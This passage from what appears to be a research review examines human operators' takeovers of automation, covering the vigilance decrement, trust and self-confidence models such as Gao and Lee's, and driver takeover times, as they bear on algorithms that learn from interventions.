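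All four versions of the aid had nearly the same d', about 2.32, but their criteria differed. The most liberal caught 91% of ready carts with a 15% false-alarm rate, while the strictest caught 67% with a 3% rate. Participants answered 96.8% of the tones whichever version they had, so they checked more often after a tone when the aid sounded more often. They did not check more on their own initiative when they had a strict aid, even though it missed a third of the ready carts.

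Zuniga and colleagues suggest that the participants followed the alarm rate and ignored the aid's errors because checking carried no significant penalty. The payoffs support this. A check that took two seconds away from the drill would lose six minerals, so it was worth making whenever the chance of a ready cart was above about 6%. The tone was right more often than not in every condition, and an ideal observer would also have answered nearly every tone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people behave when a needless takeover carries a large penalty. With about 15 people in each group, it could also have missed modest differences in unprompted checking.

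### What a long watch does to the criterion

The decline in detection over a long watch, which Bainbridge cited, is called the vigilance decrement. Hits can fall because the operator becomes less sensitive or adopts a stricter criterion, and the two have different implications for intervention learning. An operator with a stricter criterion notices the same things but acts on fewer of them, while one who has lost sensitivity is worse at telling good behaviour from bad.

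Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the disagreement to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a shift in the criterion and Jane Mackworth and Taylor attributed it to a loss of sensitivity. Mackworth and Taylor's observers responded about every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less. Some early researchers concluded that criterion shifts dominate when events are slow and that sensitivity losses grow as events speed up.

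An experiment from the late 1960s, which Klein and Feltmate also review, varied the share of trials with a target from 2% to 36%. Hits and false alarms both rose with the share of targets, so people did respond to the fault rate. Over the watch, the criterion became somewhat stricter, especially where targets were rare, and sensitivity did not change.

Operators may raise the criterion because they learn how rare faults are. Gawron notes that trainees see many signals in a short time, so they expect many on the job, and their detection then declines more steeply than experienced operators' does. Training with realistic signal rates reduced the decline.

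She also describes a "vicious circle", in which people estimate the fault rate from how often they themselves report a fault. Suppose a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, d' is 2 and one reading in 100 is a fault. An operator using the best criterion, 3.30, catches 10% of faults and reports a fault on 0.15% of readings. If the operator takes 0.15% to be the fault rate, the criterion rises to 4.27 and the hit rate drops to about 1%. The circle starts only if reports are rarer than faults. An operator who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm would report far more faults than there are, so the circle would not start.

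Looking away can also make an operator's criterion seem stricter than it is. Suppose the operator with 75% hits and 9% false alarms stops attending for 30% of the time and is otherwise unchanged. The overall rates fall to 52% and 6%. The standard formulas then give a d' of 1.58 and a criterion of 1.53, which wrongly suggests that the operator has become less sensitive and adopted a stricter criterion.

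The measure of sensitivity, d', can also mislead when false alarms are very rare. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that many common vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to calculate it reliably. Sensitivity can then appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose the true d' stays at 2 while the criterion rises from 2.5 to 3, so that hits fall from 31% to 16%. In blocks of 100 normal readings, the operator may well give no false alarms either before or after the change. Because d' can't be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, researchers substitute a small number, such as half a false alarm. The calculated d' then falls from 2.08 to 1.58.

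Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) raised this problem against the claim that sensitivity declines. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) replied in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al* that Thomson and colleagues had overlooked important parts of existing theory.

Newer experiments have not settled the matter:

- Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reach the conclusion in their title, using a task that requires continuous responses.
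- *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* compares the first and last four minutes of a watch by 129 people. It reports decisive evidence of more lapses of attention, strong evidence of a stricter criterion, and only weak evidence of reduced sensitivity.
- *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reports a large loss of sensitivity over 18 minutes. The average loss was 1.09 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. With periodic feedback it was 0.40 times, and the criterion also became less strict than it did without feedback.

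The feedback experiment used a fast pace, with a new trial every 1.2 seconds, so its result fits the old idea that pace determines which component declines. Faults are rare in most supervision of robots and vehicles, and their supervisors are probably more prone to lapses and criterion shifts. This is an extrapolation, because few vigilance tasks resemble supervising a robot.

### Does the criterion move at all?

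Balakrishnan argued in 1998 that the vigilance data do not show criterion shifts, and that people's criteria may never have been biased. His test uses confidence ratings. The operator with a criterion of 2.50 calls a reading of 2.4 "normal", although that reading is 16 times as likely with a stuck valve as with a working one. This operator's least confident "normal" answers should come from readings just below the criterion, so the likelihood ratio among those answers should be far above 1.

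*Decision criteria do not shift* (Balakrishnan and MacDonald, 2008) reports an experiment in which participants did not adopt a strict criterion, even though normal trials outnumbered signals nine to one. They were more than 30 percentage points better at recognising normal trials than signals, which a strict criterion would also produce. But the likelihood ratio for their least confident "normal" answers was about 0.98, so when they were least sure, the evidence favoured neither answer by much.

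Balakrishnan and MacDonald prefer models in which people sample evidence over time, because those models predict both the difference in accuracy and the neutral ratio. They count three published attempts to defend the criterion, by Treisman, Kornbrot, and Mueller and Weidemann. They reject the first two because neither showed that a signal detection model could fit the data.

Mueller and Weidemann proposed that the criterion wanders from trial to trial, and that the boundaries between confidence levels wander even more. A participant may then give a low confidence rating to evidence that was in fact clear, and this mixing can hide a real shift. Balakrishnan and MacDonald raised three objections:

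- The two kinds of wandering have to be in just the right proportion to bring the ratio to 1, and nothing in the theory explains why they would be.
- The same violations appear when response time replaces the confidence rating, so noisy ratings cannot be the whole cause.
- If the criterion wanders partly in response to the previous answer, holding that answer constant should raise the measured sensitivity, and it did not.

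Mueller and Weidemann responded that noise in response times could hide a shift in the same way.

Both sides accept that people report fewer faults when faults are rare, but they disagree about why. A threshold fitted to one fault rate will be wrong at another whether people raise their criterion or have to accumulate more evidence before saying "fault". The explanation does matter when estimating an operator's criterion from their takeovers, because d' and k may mix up what the operator perceived with how willing they were to act.

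### Faults that are a matter of degree

A robot can be slightly off course, whereas a valve is either stuck or not. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) adapts the method to problems that come in degrees. In its example, air traffic control, US rules define a conflict as two aircraft within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Controllers do not judge danger by those limits alone. Where many aircraft are climbing and descending, a controller may see two aircraft 8 miles apart as needing urgent action, since they may come closer while the controller is busy elsewhere. Two aircraft 6 miles apart in level cruise may cause little concern.

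Fuzzy signal detection gives each event a degree of being a fault, s, and each response a degree of being a takeover, r, both between 0 and 1. The hit is the smaller of s and r, and the false alarm is any amount by which r exceeds s. If the robot's behaviour is 0.4 of a fault and the operator takes over fully (r = 1), the takeover is 0.4 of a hit and 0.6 of a false alarm. If the operator does nothing (r = 0), the result is 0.4 of a miss and 0.6 of a correct rejection. The analyst adds these up over all events to get the rates, then calculates sensitivity and bias as usual.

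This brings signal detection closer to the value-threshold rule, which already treats badness as a matter of degree. The training labels leave out these degrees, so RLIF would give the takeover above a full penalty of −1 and the inaction a 0, although the robot behaved the same way in both cases. The weak point of the fuzzy method is the function that assigns s. For aircraft it can use the distance between them, but for a robot folding laundry somebody would have to decide what counts as 0.4 of a fault.

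### The five assumptions

Of the five assumptions, the value assumption has the most support, because the best operator would use a threshold on expected value. Even with such an operator, most takeovers can still happen during normal behaviour. If one reading in 100 is faulty and the criterion is optimal, 10,000 readings lead to about 74 takeovers when a valve is stuck and 889 when the process is normal. An algorithm that marked the moments before every takeover as bad would be wrong 92% of the time. RLIF's weaker requirement still holds, because the operator takes over on 75% of faulty readings and only 9% of normal ones.

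The fixed-threshold assumption fails even for an ideal operator, unless the model also tracks how often the operator expects the machine to fail, which is close to what human factors researchers call trust. MILE could represent this expectation in its network for the operator's mental model, but that network takes only the current situation as input. Real operators' thresholds are even harder to predict, because operators adjust them too little and the thresholds drift during a watch.

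An operator can only learn the fault rate from experience, so the momentary assumption fails too. Gai (1975), in *Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty*, also found that when successive observations were related, observers strongly tended to repeat their last decision, even if it had been wrong. An operator who behaved like this would let a fault continue partly because they had just let it pass, though Gai's detailed results come from very few people.

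The assumption that no takeover means good behaviour is weakest when the machine rarely fails. If one reading in 1,000 is a fault, knowing that the operator did nothing lowers the probability of a fault only from 0.10% to 0.07%. Training makes this worse because, as the agent improves, faults become rarer and the operator has reason to raise the criterion for taking over. The remaining faults are then more likely to pass without a takeover, and the algorithm will count them as good behaviour.

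Classical signal detection theory cannot test the promptness assumption because it covers one observation and one answer and does not model delay. Gai also studied tasks in which observers could wait for more information. His model adds up the differences between what the observer expects and what the instruments show, and signals a failure when the total is large enough. It fitted the times at which people detected instrument failures in simulated automatic landings. In this model, the delay between the start of a failure and the operator's takeover depends on how quickly the evidence builds up.

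## How do trust and self-confidence decide when process operators switch to manual control?

An operator needs to know how often the machine fails in order to set the criterion well. Human factors researchers measure something close to the operator's estimate of that failure rate by asking people, after each run of a simulated plant, how much they trust its automatic controller. Some also ask how confident people are that they can run the plant by hand. Experiments since the early 1990s suggest that operators switch to manual control when their trust falls below their self-confidence. However, two later replications of a much-cited experiment found little or no link between trust and switching.

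### The milk plant

Much of this work uses a computer simulation of a pasteurisation plant, and Muir and Moray's 1996 version has been especially influential. Jieun Lee reprogrammed it and describes the task in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater. Milk that comes out between 70 and 85°C goes to the output vat, cooler milk recirculates, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator always sets the heating by hand, but can either type in the pump's flow rate or let an automatic controller set it.

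In this plant, taking over means switching the pump to manual, and the operator can switch back at any time. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, calls this trading control. In sharing control, by contrast, the person and the machine work on the same function at once, as with power steering.

Muir and Moray varied how well the pump worked and how accurately its display showed the flow. The pump delivered the flow requested, 10% too much, or an amount that varied at random. The display was accurate, read 10% too high, or varied at random. Combining these gave nine plants. After each run, operators rated their trust by marking a 100-millimetre line. The design is useful for testing the value assumption because it separates a pump that works badly from one that works well but has an inaccurate display.

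### What predicted the switch

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments on a similar plant with three automatic controllers. This was John Lee, who published related work with Moray in 1992 and 1994. His statistical model of how much operators used the controllers has roughly this form:

use of automation now = a × (previous use) + b × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias

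The first term represents inertia, because people tend to stay in the mode they are already in. The last is a constant for each person. With this constant, the model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators relied on the controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the personal constants matched people's general attitudes to automation. The percentages need careful interpretation because they include stable differences between people, captured by a constant that the model would not have for a new operator.

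Self-confidence is the operator's belief about their own skill, which can be wrong. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* reviews an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic aid, although the aid was based on the participants' own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. It also cites a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

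Real operators therefore compare their beliefs about the automation's ability and their own, rather than the two action values in the value-threshold rule. Someone who overrates their own driving will take over from a car that drives better than they do, and an algorithm using the rule will infer from the takeover that the car was driving badly.

People may also choose a level of automation that doesn't suit them. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* (Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2018), participants picked targets out of a stream of lines and tones with help from a machine that was right 90% of the time. Those with poorer control of their attention preferred more automation. Participants did better when the researchers assigned them a fixed level than when they chose their own.

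### How trust falls and recovers

Lee and Moray found that a fault had its largest effect on trust immediately and a smaller effect over later runs. Trust also took time to recover once the fault had gone. Lee and See describe this pattern as exponential, like the cooling of a cup of tea.

When a fault is permanent, by contrast, trust falls until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it, then partly recovers. Muir and Moray, and later Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000), found that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one. If a pump always delivers 10% too much, an operator who needs 100 litres can ask for 91, but an operator cannot correct for random error in advance.

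The value-threshold rule could still hold if a predictable fault is less harmful because the operator can compensate for it. That is reasonable, but the value of the machine's action then depends on what the operator has learned about the fault. The same pump error would do less harm in the tenth run than in the first.

In both Muir and Moray's and Lee and Moray's experiments, a fault in one automatic controller reduced trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently. When automation starts out unreliable and then improves, operators trust and use it less than its later performance would justify.

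Lee and See conclude that there is no single level of reliability below which trust collapses, because the effect of a failure depends on its timing, its consequences and what the operator expected. Estimates of such a level have ranged from about 90%, by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh, to 70% or 60% in other studies.

Moray, Inagaki and Itoh hold that automation should have the final authority when a fault is time-critical. The opposing principle, human-centred automation, keeps a person in charge at all times. Inagaki gives the example of an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots pulled up as soon as the ground-proximity warning sounded, but had forgotten that the speed brake was still out. A mechanism that retracted it automatically could have prevented the crash.

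Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) acknowledge in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* that operators may not accept a machine with that authority. Time pressure also weakens the assumption that operators who don't take over didn't want to, since they may not have had time.

### Two repeats of Muir and Moray's experiment

Jieun Lee tested 12 male students on the milk plant, and later 12 engineering students, half of them women. She excluded those who let the plant crash, which left nine people to analyse in the first group and ten in the second.

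In the earlier group, trust had a modest correlation of 0.31 with the share of time on automatic, based on 324 ratings from only nine people. In the engineering group the correlation was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The faults hardly affected which mode people used. The earlier group spent between 60% and 68% of the time on automatic in each of the nine plants, and the engineering group between 23% and 31%. Three people in the earlier group used only manual control and three used only automatic, regardless of how the pump behaved.

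These results suggest that personal bias can outweigh trust, at least when faults are mild. Most operators in both groups pasteurised the great majority of their milk in every plant, so they had little to gain by switching. Lee's 1992 experiments may have shown a stronger link because trust and self-confidence varied more, or because the model included the personal constants.

The repeats also bear on the value assumption. The earlier group had less trust with a randomly wrong display (75 out of 100) than with an accurate one (83), though the display had no reliable effect on how much milk people pasteurised. The 10% pump error reduced output but had no reliable effect on overall trust. The engineering group showed the same pattern. In Muir and Moray's original study, by contrast, errors in either the pump or the display lowered trust.

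Studies also disagree about whether trust and self-confidence are independent. Lee and Moray found that they were, but in Jieun Lee's engineering group, trust in the pump and confidence in operating it had correlations of about 0.6. If the two rise and fall together, the difference between them changes little, so the operator has little reason to switch.

Researchers also disagree about how trust develops. Muir had predicted that people would first trust a machine because it was predictable, then because it seemed dependable, and finally out of faith that it would cope with new situations. She and Moray found the reverse order. Lee and See attribute this to the written description of the plant's purpose, which gave operators a reason for faith before they had any experience. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the study in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that dependability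 was the best predictor of trust instead. Long, Lee and colleagues argued in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (2022) that this failure to replicate was a reason for more repeats.

### Calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is a behavior. Workload, the effort of switching and self-confidence all affect whether trust leads to reliance, so an operator can trust a machine and still not use it.

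Calibration is the match between trust and what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability and leads to misuse. Trust that falls short, which Lee and See call distrust and others call undertrust, leads to disuse. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Under the silence assumption, those 24 hours would count as good navigation. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

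Trust also has poor resolution if large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. It has poor temporal specificity if it reflects the machine's long-run record but not moment-to-moment changes.

A missed failure is not always evidence of overtrust. People who monitor reliable automation while doing other tasks miss many of its failures, even if they are experienced pilots, whereas people who only monitor catch almost all of them. Excessive trust is one explanation. Another, which Lee and See take from Moray, is that operators sensibly check less when failures are rare and checking takes time from other work. In that case, their trust could be well calibrated even though they miss faults.

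### A preference that builds up

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, used these findings to model how operators change their minds. They extended decision field theory, Busemeyer and Townsend's 1993 model of how people deliberate before a single choice.

In their example, a fault affects either the automation or the manual controls, and the operator has to choose between them. Relying on the automation has a payoff of −500 if the automation is faulty and +500 if the manual controls are. Manual control has a payoff of +200 in the first case and −200 in the second. The operator's attention moves back and forth between the two possibilities. If w is the average share of attention given to a fault in the automation, the average advantage of automatic control is

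d = 700 × (1 − 2w)

The operator's preference starts near zero and changes by d, plus random noise, with each step of thought. The operator chooses automatic control when the preference passes a boundary θ, and manual control when it passes −θ. If w is 0.4, d is 140, so a boundary of 420 takes about three steps to reach. If w is 0.45, d is 70, and it takes about six.

This is an evidence accumulation model and predicts that people take longer over closer decisions. The boundary may also be higher when the decision is important or the operator has more time. Both predictions are a problem for the assumptions that people intervene promptly and at a fixed threshold.

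Gao and Lee extended the theory to a series of choices, where each one affects what the operator sees next. In simplified form, their model updates these quantities at every step:

belief = old belief + (actual capability − old belief) / b₁, if the operator can see the performance

belief = old belief + (initial belief − old belief) / b₀, if the operator cannot

trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × belief about the machine + noise

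self-confidence = (1 − s) × old self-confidence + s × belief about own control + noise

preference = trust − self-confidence

The operator switches to manual control when the preference for automatic control falls below −θ, and back to automatic when it rises above θ. The number s sets how quickly trust responds to new information, and b₁ is larger when the display makes the machine's performance harder to judge.

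Gao and Lee tested the model on an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice plant for 38 four-minute trials over three days. Half of the participants heard a continuous sound that tracked the state of the plant, and the others heard meaningless noise. Faults affected the automatic controller in one block of trials and manual control in another. The model accounted for between 74% and 79% of the variance in how much people used the automation. Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings by searching for a good fit to the same data, so these figures are weaker evidence of how well it would predict another experiment.

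In one condition, the model's fit depended heavily on its threshold, θ. With θ at 0.27, the model accounted for 79% of the variance. With θ at 0, the simulated operators kept switching back and forth, and the model accounted for only 6%. With θ at 0.7, they never changed their first choice, and it accounted for 4%. Real participants spent nearly every trial entirely on automatic or entirely on manual, and only a moderate threshold reproduced this pattern.

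The evidence for inertia in trust is weaker. Setting s to 1, so that trust follows belief immediately, reduced the fit only to 77%. Belief still lags behind performance in that version, and this lag may make up for the missing lag in trust. The data support some kind of threshold much more clearly than a particular account of trust.

### Two failures and a success

A simplified version of the model shows how a machine's past performance affects takeovers. Suppose an operator's trust is 0.8 and their self-confidence is 0.6. With θ at 0, they use automation when trust is higher and manual control when self-confidence is higher. Trust moves a fifth of the way towards 1 after each success and a fifth of the way towards 0 after each failure.

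| Event | Trust | Self-confidence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.60 | Automatic |
| The machine fails | 0.64 | 0.60 | Automatic |
| It fails again | 0.51 | 0.60 | Manual |
| The operator sees it succeed | 0.61 | 0.60 | Automatic |
| Or: its performance is hidden | 0.51 | 0.60 | Manual |

The two failures are identical, but the operator tolerates one and takes over after the other. Under the momentary assumption, both would have the same chance of a takeover, even in MILE with its mental model of the robot. The threshold also depends on the operator's belief about their own skill, but not on their actual skill. With self-confidence at 0.7, the operator would have taken over after one failure, and at 0.5 only after three.

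The last two rows show why it matters whether operators can see how the machine would perform while they are in control. A radar operator can check the automatic tracking without relying on it, but a pump operator can see how well an automatic pump works only when it is running. In the simplified example, the operator who can't see the machine's performance during manual control never goes back to it. In Gao and Lee's full model, however, belief slowly returns to its initial value. If trust itself moved a fiftieth of the way back to 0.8 at each step, it would pass 0.6 after 19 steps, and the operator would try the automation again without having seen any improvement.

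Gao and Lee simulated automation that develops a fault and then recovers. Operators who could see its performance went back to it sooner than those who could not. They suggest this partly explains why trust in an automatic pump did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, although people in other studies returned to repaired automation without delay.

Self-confidence has the same problem in reverse, because operators learn about their own skill only by using it. In the orange juice experiment, self-confidence rose considerably when people took manual control during automation faults. Suppose the operator in the table gains self-confidence by the same rule as trust, and both operator and machine succeed every time after the takeover. Trust starts at 0.51 and self-confidence at 0.60, and each closes a fifth of its remaining distance to 1 at each step, so trust never catches up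 and the operator returns to automation only after making a mistake.

When the threshold θ is above zero, an operator's choice also depends on the current mode. With θ at 0.1, an operator with self-confidence of 0.6 switches from automatic to manual only when trust falls below 0.5, and switches back only when trust rises above 0.7. At a trust of 0.65, the operator stays in the current mode, so two operators with the same trust and self-confidence can make different choices.

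An operator who starts with perfectly calibrated trust can still end up on manual control when the machine is better. Suppose the machine succeeds 80% of the time and the operator 60%. Three machine failures in a row lower trust to 0.51 or less from any starting point, which is below the operator's 0.6, and such a run will happen sooner or later. If the operator can't see how the machine performs after that, then in the simplified example they stay on manual control permanently.

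Slower changes in trust would help, but they would also delay the takeover when the machine breaks down. When trust moves a fifth of the way at each step, its standard deviation around 0.8 is about 0.13, so a self-confidence of 0.6 is only one and a half standard deviations away. If trust moves a twentieth of the way, the standard deviation is about 0.06, and takeovers caused by bad luck are much rarer. But if the machine broke down completely, this operator would take over after six failures instead of two. The trade-off resembles the one between false alarms and misses, except that the operator is judging the machine's record instead of a single reading.

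### Trust as a hidden state

A robot can't directly observe how much its operator trusts it, but it can infer this from takeovers and take it into account. Chen and colleagues (2018) built this idea into a robot that clears a table with a person. Their model treats trust as a hidden state, which changes over time and affects what the person does, and which the robot has to estimate.

The robot estimates the operator's trust using Bayes' rule. Suppose half of its reaches for objects are good and half are poor. A trusting operator lets 95% of the good reaches and 85% of the poor ones go ahead. A wary operator lets 60% of the good ones and only 10% of the poor ones go ahead. If the robot starts with a 50% probability that the operator is trusting, one reach without a takeover raises that probability to 72%. A takeover instead lowers it to 13%. The robot then adjusts the estimate for how the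 result of the reach probably changed the operator's trust, and repeats the calculation at the next reach.

With this estimate, the robot can choose what to do next partly for its effect on trust. It might start with a plastic bottle and leave the wine glass until the person has seen it succeed. But more trust is not always better. If the robot often drops glasses, clearing the table is safer when the person is wary enough to stop it.

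By the same numbers, how much a learner can conclude when nobody takes over depends on how much the operator trusts the robot. A reach that goes ahead raises the probability that it was a good one from 50% to 86% if the operator is wary, but only to 53% if the operator is trusting. An algorithm that gives both reaches the same label treats them as equally strong evidence, and the difference in their strength grows as the robot earns more trust.

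## What changes when the machine asks the person to take over?

Plant operators choose when to switch a pump to manual, so trust and self-confidence can influence the choice. A takeover request removes much of that freedom, because the person has little time to respond. In most experiments researchers also tell participants to respond, so the results mainly show how long people take and how well they then drive. These results are good evidence about the promptness assumption and some evidence about the silence assumption, but they show very little about how badly a machine has to behave before people step in.

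### A takeover request, step by step

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment whose measurements many later studies adopted. BMW employees sat in a simulator while the car drove itself at 120 km/h in the right lane of a three-lane motorway. Meanwhile, they did a visual search on a screen, a secondary task that took their eyes and attention off the road. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring, but that they had to take control if it issued a request.

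The request to take over came after about 14 minutes, as a tone and an icon. At the same moment, the car in front swerved away and uncovered a crash blocking the lane. The time budget is the time from the request until the car would reach the crash if nobody acted. Half of the drivers had 5 seconds and the others had 7, which is 167 or 233 metres at 120 km/h.

Gold and colleagues then timed each step of the response: the first glance away from the task, the first look at the road, the hands reaching the wheel, and the first deliberate input. They counted an input as deliberate if the driver turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or moved the brake pedal by more than 10% of its range. The takeover time runs from the request to that input. They judged the quality of the manoeuvre from the acceleration forces, the car's path, and whether the driver checked the mirrors and blind spot. A comparison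 group drove the same road by hand, without any warning.

| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First braking after the request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering after the request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Strongest acceleration, after automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Strongest acceleration, driving by hand | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers with two more seconds began braking one second later. If drivers held a constant speed until they braked, the average driver with the short budget started braking 98 metres from the crash and had to decelerate at 5.7 m/s² to stop in time. The average driver with the long budget had 130 metres left and needed 4.3 m/s². If the second driver had started braking as soon after the request as the first, 3.4 m/s² would have been enough.

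Few drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. Three of the drivers given 5 seconds stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The groups were small, with 28 drivers taking over from automation and only 13 driving manually. The difference in acceleration was statistically significant between automated and manual driving, but not between the two time budgets.

### How long people take

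Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out what made the difference, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
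|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A request, instead of only a visible hazard | −0.58 s |
| The second takeover, instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| An audible request, instead of a visual one | −1.41 s |

The last figure rests on five or fewer studies. The first figure matters most for modelling operators, because it shows that people do not take over as fast as they can. Zhang and colleagues distinguish drivers' ability to respond quickly from their motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over. This explanation fits the finding that older people did not consistently take over later, even though their simple reactions are slower.

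Drivers are under much less pressure when they take over for a planned motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 drivers either monitor the system or read a newspaper, then asked them to resume control when nothing was wrong. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the simulated car travelled at 70 mph and the requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which the car would cover 60 to 800 metres. Those who were reading were slower and varied more. Eriksson warned that a lead time taken from emergency studies, such as seven seconds, could make people swerve or brake harshly when there was no need to hurry.

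Nearly all of these studies took place in simulators. In one exception, *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, 20 people took over in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco, and they too became faster with experience. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, also report data on 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

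This variation is a problem for algorithms that assume the operator responds promptly. For an agent that acts ten times a second, the average of 2.72 seconds is a delay of 27 steps, and Eriksson and Stanton's range is 19 to 257 steps, so no fixed window suits both the fastest and the slowest takeovers. Takeover times also have a long tail of slow responses, so an average delay understates how late some takeovers come.

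Researchers disagree about the best time budget. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds but most safely with 7, another that found 6 seconds best, and a third in which drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. Liang and colleagues conclude from 100 articles that takeovers improve as the budget grows beyond the time the driver needs, then get worse if it becomes too long. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. A request that comes too early can look like a false alarm, and the driver may ignore it.

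### Why response times do not reveal a threshold

After a request, the value-threshold rule predicts a takeover almost regardless of the threshold. Suppose that hitting the crash in Gold and colleagues' experiment is worth −1,000 and avoiding it is worth 0. If the car will not avoid the crash by itself, the driver's action is worth 1,000 more than the car's, so the rule predicts a takeover whether the driver's threshold δ is 1 or 500. Observing the takeover shows only that δ is below 1,000, which was already expected.

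Response times partly reflect judgement, because people wait longer when they have more time. A more tolerant driver might therefore respond later, but drivers are judging how urgent the situation is when control is coming back to them anyway. Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, measured the two parts of the response separately.

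Thirty drivers watched videos while their simulated car followed another at 80 km/h. When their car asked them to take over, the car ahead either kept its speed or braked at 2 or 4 m/s². Drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the button that returned the car to manual mode. That time did not reliably change with the braking of the car ahead, the following distance or fog. The time from the button press to the first real use of the pedals or steering was shorter when the car ahead braked. It averaged 5.29 seconds when that car kept its speed, 3.65 when it braked at 2 m/s² and 2.73 when it braked at 4 m/s².

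Participants therefore pressed the button because they were asked to, and used the controls in response to what happened on the road. When the car ahead kept its speed, a driver following the value-threshold rule had no reason to take over, but participants still pressed the button because the instructions told them to.

Some studies also leave out the worst responses. Zhang and colleagues note that published average takeover times omit drivers who never reacted, which makes the averages too low. Li, Xuan and Li (2023), in *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, gave 40 drivers 3 or 5 seconds to avoid an obstacle and deleted the data from runs that ended in a collision. Their results describe successful takeovers, and the same request may have left other drivers too little time.

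### The first seconds of control

In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept collisions in their analysis and tried to predict them. In their simulator, 41 drivers each made 32 requested takeovers while approaching roadworks at 100 km/h, with 4 to 10 seconds' warning. Pressing the brake switched the automation off. The model starts at that point, so it covers how people drive after taking over but not their decision to take over.

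The model is a simulated driver, trained by reinforcement learning, with three human limits:

- The driver misjudges distances, and the error grows with distance. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres close up and 3 metres at 150 metres, it is about 1.3 metres at 60 metres.
- The driver dislikes looming. The model subtracts c × tanh(looming) from the reward, where tanh is a function that levels off at 1. With c at 5, the penalty is 0.8 at six seconds to collision and 3.8 at one second.
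- The driver's actions take effect late, by up to two seconds.

The size of each limit can change from moment to moment. The program keeps 20 guesses about the driver, uses each to simulate the last half second, and gives more weight to the guesses whose simulations match what the driver did. It then simulates the next three seconds to predict whether a collision will occur.

In 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, the program gave at least half a second's warning in 89.5%. The same kind of simulated driver without the human limits did so in 41.5%, and a calculation that assumed every vehicle kept its speed and direction did so in 22%. These are only hit rates, because every case was a collision, and a program that always gave a warning would score 100%. False-alarm rates on safe takeovers would make the comparison more informative.

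Sun and colleagues report that the 200 cases were about 57% of all the collisions, which implies about 350 collisions in 1,312 takeovers, or more than one in four. A person who has taken over may not have the situation under control, so an algorithm that copies the operator's actions from the first step could copy a good deal of bad driving.

### Alarms in the control room

In process control, alarms serve as takeover requests. Operators cannot watch every indicator, so alarms alert them to readings they have not noticed. Unlike drivers in most simulator studies, operators usually have to judge whether an alarm needs a response.

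Research on alarms distinguishes compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, not acting when no alarm sounds because the operator takes the silence to mean that all is well. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* credits the distinction to Meyer and others. False alarms give operators reason to comply less, while misses give them reason to rely less.

The value of each depends on the alarm's setting. For the valve that sticks once in 100 readings and an alarm with a d' of 2, the table compares a sensitive setting (criterion 0.5) with a strict one (criterion 2.5).

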